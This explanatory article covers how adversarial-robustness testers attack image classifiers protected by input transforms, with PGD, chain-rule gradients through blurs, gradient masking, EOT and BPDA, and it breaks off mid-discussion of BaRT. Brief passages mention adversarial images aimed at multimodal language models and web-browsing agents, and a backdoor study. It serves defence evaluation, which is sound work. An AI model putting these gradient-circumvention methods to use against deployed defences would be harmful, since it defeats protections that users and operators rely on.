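# Why deterministic, differentiable input transforms are used to test adversarial defences

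## What does a gradient-based attack need from the defence it tests?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, reprinted in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice.

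Many proposed defences apply an input transform, such as blurring, resizing, compressing or adding noise to an image, to try to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the input. People who test these defences generally prefer transforms that are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and differentiable, meaning that they can calculate how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. Differentiability gives the attacker a gradient to follow, and determinism ensures that the tester later scores the same function that was attacked.

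Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

### What the attacker may do and know

A claim of robustness means little unless the defender says which attacks the defence should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's usual goal is to make the model give any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give one particular wrong answer.

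The attacker's capability is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each pixel separately. With ε = 8/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move up or down by at most 8. The ℓ2 norm caps the overall size of the change instead, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot if the rest are unchanged. Researchers pick budgets small enough that the correct label should not change. These limits are artificial, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

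The standard assumption is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. A defence may still hold a small secret, like a cipher's key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, let the attacker know the distribution of a defence's random choices but not the values it will draw at test time.

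An attacker with this much knowledge can tailor the attack to the defence, which is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, because existing attacks and their settings were developed for existing defences and may fail against a new one.

### Projected gradient descent

Most tests start from the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, in the form described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for defences.

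PGD works on the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it, using the gradient, which lists for every pixel how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Writing f for the model, y for the correct label and L for the loss, one step under the ℓ∞ norm is

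$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\right)\right)$$

The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then resets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, and the attack repeats these steps from the new point.

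For example, with a budget ε of 8, a pixel whose original value is 128 must stay between 120 and 136. If the random start puts it at 125 and its gradient stays positive, steps of 2 raise it to 127, 129, 131, 133 and 135. The next step would reach 137, so the projection sets it to 136. The attack updates every other pixel at the same time, using the sign of that pixel's own gradient. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. It takes less computation and is usually much weaker.

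PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry in its update, so it can still work when the sizes of the entries are somewhat off. It fails if the gradient is zero, because the pixels then don't change, or if the signs are unrelated to the loss, because the pixels then move in arbitrary directions. The attack therefore needs a usable gradient, meaning one that exists, is correct, and points towards changes that raise the loss.

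PGD is hard to beat by much when it has a good gradient. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using the same gradient information would find much better solutions. Their experiments used ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks with no input transform in front, so the result doesn't justify the same trust in PGD against a defence that interferes with the gradient.

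### Where the gradient comes from

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and backpropagation finds its gradient by working through that chain in reverse. In the forward pass, the computer feeds in the image and records the intermediate results up to the loss. In the backward pass, it starts from the loss and calculates how much a small change in the last operation's input would change the loss. It then multiplies by the local slope of the operation before, and repeats this step back through the network. Training uses this calculation to find the slopes for the weights, while an attacker continues it back to the pixels.

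Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass. Without it, the gradient can be estimated by changing each pixel value separately and measuring the effect on the loss. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 model evaluations to estimate a single gradient this way for a 200 by 200 colour image, and a typical attack needs a hundred or more gradients per image.

The saving depends on every operation in the chain having an informative slope. The slopes are multiplied together, so if one operation's slope is zero everywhere, the gradient at the pixels is also zero, whatever the other slopes are.

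### The whole pipeline

With an input transform t in front, the defended model is f(t(x)). The attacker controls x, the image before the transform, while f receives only t(x). The chain rule gives the gradient that the attack needs:

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) = J_t(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed image z. An attack on f alone would use only this factor. The other factor, J_t, is a table of the rates at which each output pixel of the transform changes with each input pixel.

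An attack that leaves that table out can fail, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the transform is a crude blur that replaces both pixels with their average, and the loss of f rises at a rate of 3 with the first value it receives and falls at a rate of 1 with the second. Using the gradient of f alone, the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. The average does not change, so f receives the same image as before. With the blur included, each input pixel passes half of its change to each output, so the gradient for each pixel is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. An attacker who uses this gradient brightens both pixels by α, which raises the average by α and the loss by about 2α.

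The blur and f are the same in both attempts. A tester who saw only the first might think the blur stopped the attack, when the attack failed because it followed the gradient of the wrong function. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) therefore advise testers to attack the full defence and, in particular, to include pre-processing functions wherever they can.

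A transform with random settings raises a different problem. Each draw of the settings gives a new t and hence a new function f(t(x)), so a gradient that is correct for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers can partly work around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. For transforms with no usable gradient, a partial remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the transform with a differentiable approximation during the backward pass.

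### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Testers summarise an attack's results as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports results for 98 robust models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the models classify 87.49% of the unaltered images correctly and 53.44% after an attack with a budget of 8/255.

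The second figure is an upper bound, so the true value is at most 53.44%. An image counts in the model's favour when the attack finds no adversarial example, but one may still exist. To prove that none does, a tester would have to rule out every permitted change to the image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this is computationally intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that some images are safe, but that bound is often far too low. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

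A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 unmodified models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

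The robust accuracies AutoAttack reports are also upper bounds. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a model called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. A variant of PGD combined with BPDA handles the gradient better and lowers that score to 73.10%, which puts a rival at 73.71% in first place.

When an attack fails, either few adversarial examples exist within the budget or the attack was bad at finding them. Carlini and colleagues warn that the second is very often true, because the tester made some correctable error in applying the attack. If the transform doesn't pass a correct gradient back to the pixels, a failed attack gives little evidence either way. A correct gradient removes one large source of error, so the failure becomes some evidence that few adversarial examples exist within the budget.

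### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence resists gradient-based attacks because its gradient is hidden, even though adversarial examples exist. It can happen unintentionally. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model so confident that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. They divided the model's raw class scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions because the highest score stays highest. This restored the gradient, and the measured robust accuracy fell. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data to the same limits of computer arithmetic.

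Other defences mask the gradient by construction. Athalye and colleagues call the result obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or the input, and a single sample misjudges the true gradient.
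- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink towards zero or grow out of control on the way back through a very long computation, such as a defence that runs a network many times in a loop.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks built for each of the seven broke six completely and one partially, under the defenders' own threat models. Five of the seven used input transforms, which alter the input before classification. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

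Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but later work found the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they chose, even though the researchers who proposed them had already tried some adaptive attack on nearly all of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them.

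Croce and colleagues, who maintain the RobustBench leaderboard, accept only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, a fully deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop. They exclude models with zero gradients because these require weaker gradient-free attacks or custom attacks that are hard to standardise. An optimisation loop makes backpropagation very difficult or extremely computationally demanding. Randomness adds noise to the gradient, and it also changes how robust accuracy must be defined, because a random model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. They accept that these rules could bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

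## Why does a fixed, differentiable transform leave the attack a correct gradient?

A fixed blur in front of a classifier is in effect one more layer of the network. Backpropagation applies the chain rule through this layer as through any other, so an attacker can still compute the gradient of the whole pipeline. The derivatives of the most common image transforms are simple enough to work out by hand.

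### From the model's input back to the pixels

To derive the chain-rule formula for the attacker's gradient, suppose the attacker changes an image x by a small amount δ. If the transform t is differentiable, its output changes by approximately Jδ. J is the table of rates in that formula, called the Jacobian of t, with one row for each output pixel and one column for each input pixel. The model then receives approximately z + Jδ instead of z = t(x).

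Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to z, taken at z = t(x). Multiplying each entry of g by the change in the matching pixel of z, and adding up the results, gives the approximate change in the loss. With Jδ as the change in z, this becomes

$$L(f(t(x+\delta)), y) - L(f(t(x)), y) \approx g^{\top} J \delta = (J^{\top} g)^{\top} \delta$$

The gradient with respect to x is by definition the vector that multiplies δ in such an approximation, so it equals the transposed Jacobian times g.

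J converts changes in the input pixels into changes in the output pixels, and its transpose converts the loss's gradient with respect to the output pixels into its gradient with respect to the input pixels. If an input pixel affects five output pixels, its gradient is the sum of their five gradients, each weighted by how strongly the input pixel affects that output pixel.

Backpropagation computes the product of the transposed Jacobian and g directly, without storing J. For a 224 by 224 colour image that the transform doesn't resize, J has about 22.7 billion entries.

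### Fixed blurs, crops, resizes and rotations are matrices

*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2015) describes a component that crops, shifts, scales and rotates images inside a neural network. For each output pixel, it computes a location in the input image and takes a weighted sum of the input pixels near that location. Under bilinear interpolation, a common choice, the weight of an input pixel falls steadily from 1 to 0 as its distance from the location grows from zero to one pixel. In a single row of pixels, an output pixel that samples position 2.3 therefore receives 0.7 of pixel 2 and 0.3 of pixel 3.

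These weights depend on the settings, such as the angle or the crop position, not on the brightness of any pixel. Once the settings are fixed, the weights are constants and the transform is a linear map, t(x) = Bx, whose Jacobian is B for every image.

A blur's matrix has the blur's weights in each row. A crop's matrix has a single 1 in each row, which selects the pixel to keep. For resizing and rotation, each row holds interpolation weights, at most four of which are nonzero if the interpolation is bilinear. Padding the image with black pixels adds rows of zeros. If a defence applies several of these transforms in turn, their matrices can be multiplied into one.

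On the backward pass, the transpose of the crop's matrix returns each gradient entry to its pixel's original position and gives the discarded pixels a gradient of zero. Zero is correct because the discarded pixels cannot affect the model's output.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that cropping is indexing and rescaling is linear, so an adversary can attack the transform and the model as a single network. They conclude that such a defence fails completely. Athalye and colleagues are more cautious, saying that when a preprocessor is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through the combined network is often enough to bypass it.

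All this assumes the software keeps fractional pixel values. Many image libraries round to whole numbers after resizing, and rounding is not linear even though the resize is.

### A two-pixel blur worked through

Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2), on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence blurs it with the matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the model computes the score 2z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.71 from the blurred pixels. A positive score means a correct answer, so the attacker tries to push the score below zero while moving each pixel by at most 0.1. The blurred image is (0.5, 0.3), and the clean score is 0.14.

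An attacker who ignores the blur uses the model's own gradient, (2, −0.5). The signs suggest darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. An attacker who includes the blur multiplies that gradient by the transposed matrix:

$$B^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 0.5 \\ 0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.375 \\ 0.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

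Both entries are positive, so this attacker darkens both pixels.

| Attack | Image before the blur | Image after the blur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.14 |
| Ignores the blur | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.35) | 0.015 |
| Differentiates through the blur | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.01 |

The attackers disagree only about the second pixel. Brightening it raises the score at a net rate of 0.125, because the blur passes a quarter of the change to z₁, which raises the score at a rate of 0.5, while the effect through z₂ lowers it at a rate of 0.375.

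Ignoring the blur is an easy mistake to miss here because the attack still nearly succeeds. The score falls at every step, as it would in a working attack, but stops just short of zero. An attack that ignores the blur needs a budget above 0.112 per pixel, while one that accounts for it needs only a budget above about 0.093. For any budget between those figures, a tester who ignored the blur would wrongly report that the model withstands attack.

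*MissClick* (2026), which describes an attack on models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click, reports a much larger drop in attack success when the attacker does not account for the transform. A light blur or JPEG compression cut the success rate of the untargeted attack from about 75% to below 21% on one model, and from about 73% to below 17% on another. The paper notes that these figures do not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

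Other results from 2026 support that caution. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that makes a small model on a device unsure of its answer, so that the device sends the image to a larger, costlier model in the cloud. Attacks adapted to the preprocessing defeated the twelve preprocessing defences it tried. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested compression, smoothing and added noise as protection for simulated robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. These defences gave limited recovery against adaptive attacks.

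### An early white-box analysis

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues worked out the attacker's gradient for a linear transform. Their defence uses principal component analysis to reduce each image to the k directions in which the training images vary most, and they trained the classifier on the reduced images. Because the reduction is a matrix B, the defended model is f(Bx), and the attacker's gradient is the transpose of B times the gradient of f. To attack a neural network, they added B as a linear layer after the input.

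Their clearest numbers come from a linear classifier for handwritten digits, where the defence cut each image from 784 values to 80. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99% of images without the defence. With the defence in place, it succeeded on 2% when the attacker did not know about the defence and on 19.75% when the attacker knew everything. A tester who ran only the uninformed attack would have underestimated the success rate about tenfold. Not all of that gap comes from the attacker not knowing the matrix, because the uninformed attacker also worked from a classifier trained without the defence.

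The 19.75% figure is more reliable than most figures of its kind because an exact formula gives the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's answer. No attack limited to the same size of change could do better, so the retrained classifier really was harder to fool.

The evidence for neural networks was weaker. On a small network with images reduced to 40 values and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, a single step along the gradient fooled the defended model on 16.7% of images, while a stronger iterative attack fooled it on 29.5%. Both attacks computed the gradient through B correctly, so the single-step attack did worse because its search was weaker. On a convolutional network, the kind then standard for images, Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal gain in security.

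They wanted the nearest adversarial example to lie further away, and they also said they were not trying to make adversarial examples computationally hard to find. An attacker with a correct gradient can test whether the distance increased.

### Two properties, four combinations

In the same year, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, took the opposite approach, crediting the strength of their best defences to "their non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". *MOAT* (2026), which defends image models against attacks that make them use more computation, also names randomness and non-differentiability as its two key design choices for making adaptive attacks difficult. It gets the randomness from resizing by a random factor and the non-differentiability from rounding.

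A transform can be fixed or differentiable without being both. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size, then pads it randomly with zeros to a width of 331. Each draw is an ordinary resize followed by padding, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix and so has an exact gradient. The difficulty is that the matrix changes from one draw to the next.

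Rounding is deterministic, but it gives an attack no useful gradient. If a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, 0.60 and 0.61 both become 0.6 on every run. Because a small change to a pixel almost never changes the output, the gradient is zero except at the thresholds between levels, where it doesn't exist.

The table below includes some other defences. Bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. Total variation minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

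| | Usable gradient in the pixels | No usable gradient in the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Fixed blur, fixed crop, fixed resize. Attack: PGD through the whole pipeline. | Bit-depth reduction, JPEG at a fixed quality, thermometer encoding. Attack: PGD with BPDA. |
| **Random** | Random crop and rescale, random resize and pad, added Gaussian noise. Attack: PGD with EOT. | Total variation minimisation with random pixel dropping, image quilting. Attack: PGD with EOT and BPDA. |

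Five of these entries are defences from Guo and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues matched the attack to each defence, using EOT alone against cropping and rescaling, BPDA alone against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against total variation minimisation and quilting. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues considered.

Attackers still handle transforms differently depending on whether they are differentiable. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests three deterministic defences against adversarial images aimed at a language model that also accepts pictures: blur, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. The attack backpropagates through the real blur operation, which is already differentiable. For JPEG it uses a differentiable approximation, and for bit-depth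 reduction it treats the rounding step as if it had a usable slope.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports results for two of the other cells, from a test in which AI agents view web shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, robust accuracy fell from 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it to 8.3% against one who used BPDA. With random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker averaged over two draws of the noise at each step. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but the ranges before and after do not overlap for either defence.

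These repairs can work well, but each adds a choice that the tester may get wrong, such as which stand-in to use or how many draws to average. A fixed blur requires neither choice, which is a practical reason for benchmarks to keep to the top left cell, as Croce and colleagues do. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for models that face several types of attack at once, follows the same rules.

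### What determinism adds

With a fixed transform, the attacker attacks the same function that the tester scores. Suppose the blur in the example were instead drawn at random, and the weights drawn at scoring time were 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 0.75 and 0.25. The attacked image (0.5, 0.1) would then score 0.04 and count as correctly classified, even though the attacker had followed an exact gradient. No change within the budget gives a wrong answer under this weaker blur, so whether the image is vulnerable depends on the draw.

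A fixed transform also makes results repeatable. If a tester saves an adversarial image, anyone with the same model and transform can run it again and get the same wrong answer, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. PGD usually starts from a random point, so two attacks on the same image may produce different adversarial images, but one saved image that the model gets wrong is enough to prove that the model is vulnerable on that input.

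Determinism also lets the tester check the gradient with finite differences, by changing one pixel slightly and dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel. In the example, raising the first pixel from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the score from 0.14 to 0.15375. Dividing the rise of 0.01375 by 0.01 gives 1.375, which matches the gradient from the chain rule. Checking a few pixels this way takes little computation and can reveal a transform the tester left out of the backward pass.

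The same check fails if the transform changes between runs. If the first run used the 0.75 blur and the second used the 0.8 blur, the score would go from 0.14 to 0.19, and the measured slope for the second pixel would be 5 instead of the true 0.125. Almost all of that comes from the change of blur. A smaller step increases the error, because the tester divides the same unwanted change by a smaller number.

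A passed check shows only that the gradient is correct. Rounding also passes if the measurement step is small enough, because backpropagation and measurement both give a gradient of zero.

### Differentiable in the pixels or in the settings

Whether rotation is hard to differentiate depends on what the attacker may change. If the defence always rotates by 10 degrees and the attacker edits pixels, the transform is a fixed matrix and the gradient is exact. If the attacker chooses the angle, the attack needs the gradient with respect to the angle, which behaves much worse.

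*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studied attackers who rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size. The rotation and shift were built from spatial transformer blocks, so the attack could compute gradients for both. Even so, 200 steps of gradient ascent were much less effective than a grid search over all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction. The grid search cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 model from 93% to 3%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search works best for these transformations, and found that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only a little further.

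When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many local maxima where gradient ascent can get stuck. Bilinear interpolation probably makes this worse. In a row of pixels, the slope of the output with respect to position at 2.3 is the value of pixel 3 minus the value of pixel 2, so it depends on only those two pixels and changes abruptly when the position passes 3. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) proposes a different sampling method because of these poor gradients.

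A grid search is feasible because the attacker has only three settings to vary. An image has thousands of pixels, which is too many for a grid search, so the attacker needs the gradient to choose how to change them.

Nearest-pixel sampling gives each output pixel the value of the closest input pixel. Its matrix therefore contains only zeros and ones, and the gradient with respect to the input pixels is exact. The gradient with respect to the transform's settings is zero almost everywhere, because the sampling rounds coordinates to find the closest pixel. This doesn't affect a tester who resizes images to a fixed size, since the attack then needs only the gradient with respect to the pixels.

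Some transforms compute their settings from the image. In Jaderberg and colleagues' component, for example, a small network computes the crop or rotation from the input. Such a transform is still deterministic, but it isn't a single fixed matrix, because its settings change with the image. Changing a pixel therefore affects the output both directly and through the settings. The full gradient includes both effects, so if the tester's code treats the computed settings as constants, it produces an incomplete gradient.

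### Kinks at isolated points

Many functions have kinks, points where the slope changes abruptly and no single derivative exists. Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1 inside the range and 0 outside, with kinks at 0 and 1. Bilinear sampling has kinks as a function of the sampling coordinates, but not as a function of the pixel values. Neural networks that use the common ReLU function also have many kinks, because ReLU returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.

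Software still has to return a gradient at points where a function has no derivative. PyTorch, a neural network library, returns the true derivative where one exists. At a kink in a convex function, it returns a value in the range between the slopes on either side, including the slopes themselves. For ReLU at 0, it returns 0.

Kinks are normally harmless because an attack rarely lands exactly on one, and the next step moves it elsewhere. *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) proves that the chain rule holds for ReLU networks at almost every input. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) extends the justification to nearly all functions used in deep learning. Rounding is also differentiable at almost every input, but its slope there is zero, so it gives the attack no useful gradient. A transform therefore needs both rare kinks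 and informative slopes between them.

Clipping can cause a similar problem. Many pixels in real photographs are exactly black or exactly white, and the clipping function has kinks at those values. If the software returns a slope of 0 there, the attack cannot move those pixels until something else shifts them off the boundary.

A guarantee that the gradient is correct at "almost every input" still allows errors on any finite set of inputs, and a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, as Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) note in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and so has a slope of 1, yet standard software returns 0 at x = 0. Lee, Park and Aiken add many shifted copies of this expression to construct a function whose computed slope is wrong at every number the computer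 can represent.

Ordinary networks look much less prone to incorrect derivatives. Lee and colleagues prove that if every layer has a separate adjustable constant for each of its outputs, the software computes the correct derivative wherever one exists. They also show that, for a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, at most about 0.02% of parameter settings fall on a kink. But these results concern gradients with respect to the weights, and an attacker needs gradients with respect to the input.

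Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that one can build a network with almost any chosen outputs and, independently, almost any chosen computed gradients with respect to its inputs. A defender could in principle use this to hide the true gradient even though every operation looks differentiable. The proof doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such networks. A finite-difference check could expose one, because it measures how the loss changes without relying on the computed gradient.

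## What goes wrong when the transform has no usable gradient?

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one pixel has the value 0.52. The model receives 0.5, and still does if the attacker raises the pixel to 0.53 or 0.54, but at 0.55 the rounded value jumps to 0.6. The derivative of the rounding function is zero on both sides of the jump, so backpropagation gives this pixel a gradient of zero, even if the jump to 0.6 would fool the model.

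PGD therefore leaves the pixel wherever the random start put it. Under a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker could have raised the pixel to 0.551. The model would then have received a value 0.1 higher, more than three times the change to the pixel.

Rounding does protect some pixels. A pixel at 0.50 can rise only to 0.531, which still rounds to 0.5. But if pixel values are spread evenly, about 31% of them lie close enough below a threshold for the attacker to push them over it, and each of those then changes by 0.1. The average change over all pixels is 0.031, the same as without rounding, so there is little reason to expect much protection from the rounding itself. PGD cannot find these changes because the gradient through the rounding step is zero.

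### The same staircase in real defences

Bit-depth reduction is this kind of rounding with a different number of levels. Thermometer encoding has the same flat steps. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The encoding was meant to break up the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which some researchers blame for adversarial examples, but Athalye and colleagues found that it mainly shattered the gradient.

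JPEG compression turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 coefficients, which describe how much of each coarse or fine pattern the block contains. It divides every coefficient by a number that is larger for stronger compression, then rounds the result to a whole number. Decoding reverses every step except the rounding. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which alters personal photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes, identifies this rounding as the central obstacle to optimising through JPEG. Pixels affect the decoded image only through the rounded coefficients, so the gradient is zero for every pixel.

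An optimisation loop can also leave a defence without a usable gradient. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tries to clean an image by repeated optimisation before classifying it, and describes the result as not readily differentiable because of this loop and the clipping inside it.

### BPDA with the identity as stand-in

BPDA gets around the missing derivative by using a different function on the way back. One step of the attack goes as follows:

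1. Run the current image through the real transform and the model, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss through the model, which gives the gradient with respect to the transformed image.
3. At the transform, use the derivative of a differentiable stand-in instead of the transform's own.
4. Move the original pixels along the resulting gradient, project them back into the budget and repeat.

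The simplest stand-in is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so the attack copies the gradient straight across:

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

This special case is the straight-through estimator, which researchers first used to train neural networks that contain rounding. In the one-pixel example, suppose the loss rises with the value the model receives. The true gradient is zero at the starting value, so an attacker following it would not move the pixel. With the estimator, the attacker raises the pixel in steps of 0.01, to 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. The first two steps leave the loss unchanged, and the third raises it by taking the pixel over the threshold.

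Athalye and colleagues justify using the identity as a stand-in for transforms whose output is close to their input. Rounding fits that condition well, since it moves a value by at most 0.05 in the example. Its staircase graph is flat almost everywhere but rises at an average slope of 1, like the identity.

The identity is a poor approximation of a transform that moves content around. If a defence mirrored the image, the attack would assign each pixel the gradient that belongs to the pixel on the opposite side. The identity also can't approximate thermometer encoding, because that encoding turns one number into ten.

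### Learned and smoothed stand-ins

In its general form, BPDA can use any differentiable function whose output is close to the real transform's. The attacker can write this function by hand or train a neural network to imitate the transform. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients were still useful over many steps, though BPDA often needed more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Their attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps.

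They also found that the real transform has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the stand-in in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The attacker is then optimising against a different defence from the one that will be scored.

For thermometer encoding, they replaced the sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The stand-in for the entry with threshold k/l, where l is the number of levels, is

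$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

This function is zero below the threshold and rises with slope 1 above it, so each pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the entries whose thresholds the pixel's value exceeds.

The table compares each defence's accuracy under the strongest attacks its proposers reported with its accuracy under the attacks Athalye and colleagues built. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a more probable image nearby.

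| Defence | Images | Proposers' attack | Attack with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest input transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The 30% in the second row is well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without thermometer encoding. The defenders had trained the model on examples from their own attack. That attack worked directly on the ones and zeros and was comparatively weak, so the model had not been trained against a stronger one.

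The third row doesn't show the effect of BPDA alone, because the strongest transformations are also random, so the attack on them also needed EOT. That attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class for each image and succeeded every time. Against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, the identity function was a good enough substitute for the transform when computing gradients.

BPDA did less well against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that some of the images the generator can produce are adversarial, and a perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged. The actual search for the closest image is imperfect and alters them. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images, so the measured robust accuracy was 55%, although a perfect version of the defence would have none.

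### When BPDA overstates robustness

A test of the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) shows how much a poor approximation of a transform can mislead. BaRT, which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies randomly selected image transforms in a random order. They reported a 24-fold increase in robust accuracy over earlier defences. Some of the transforms have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transforms and attacked the defence with BPDA.

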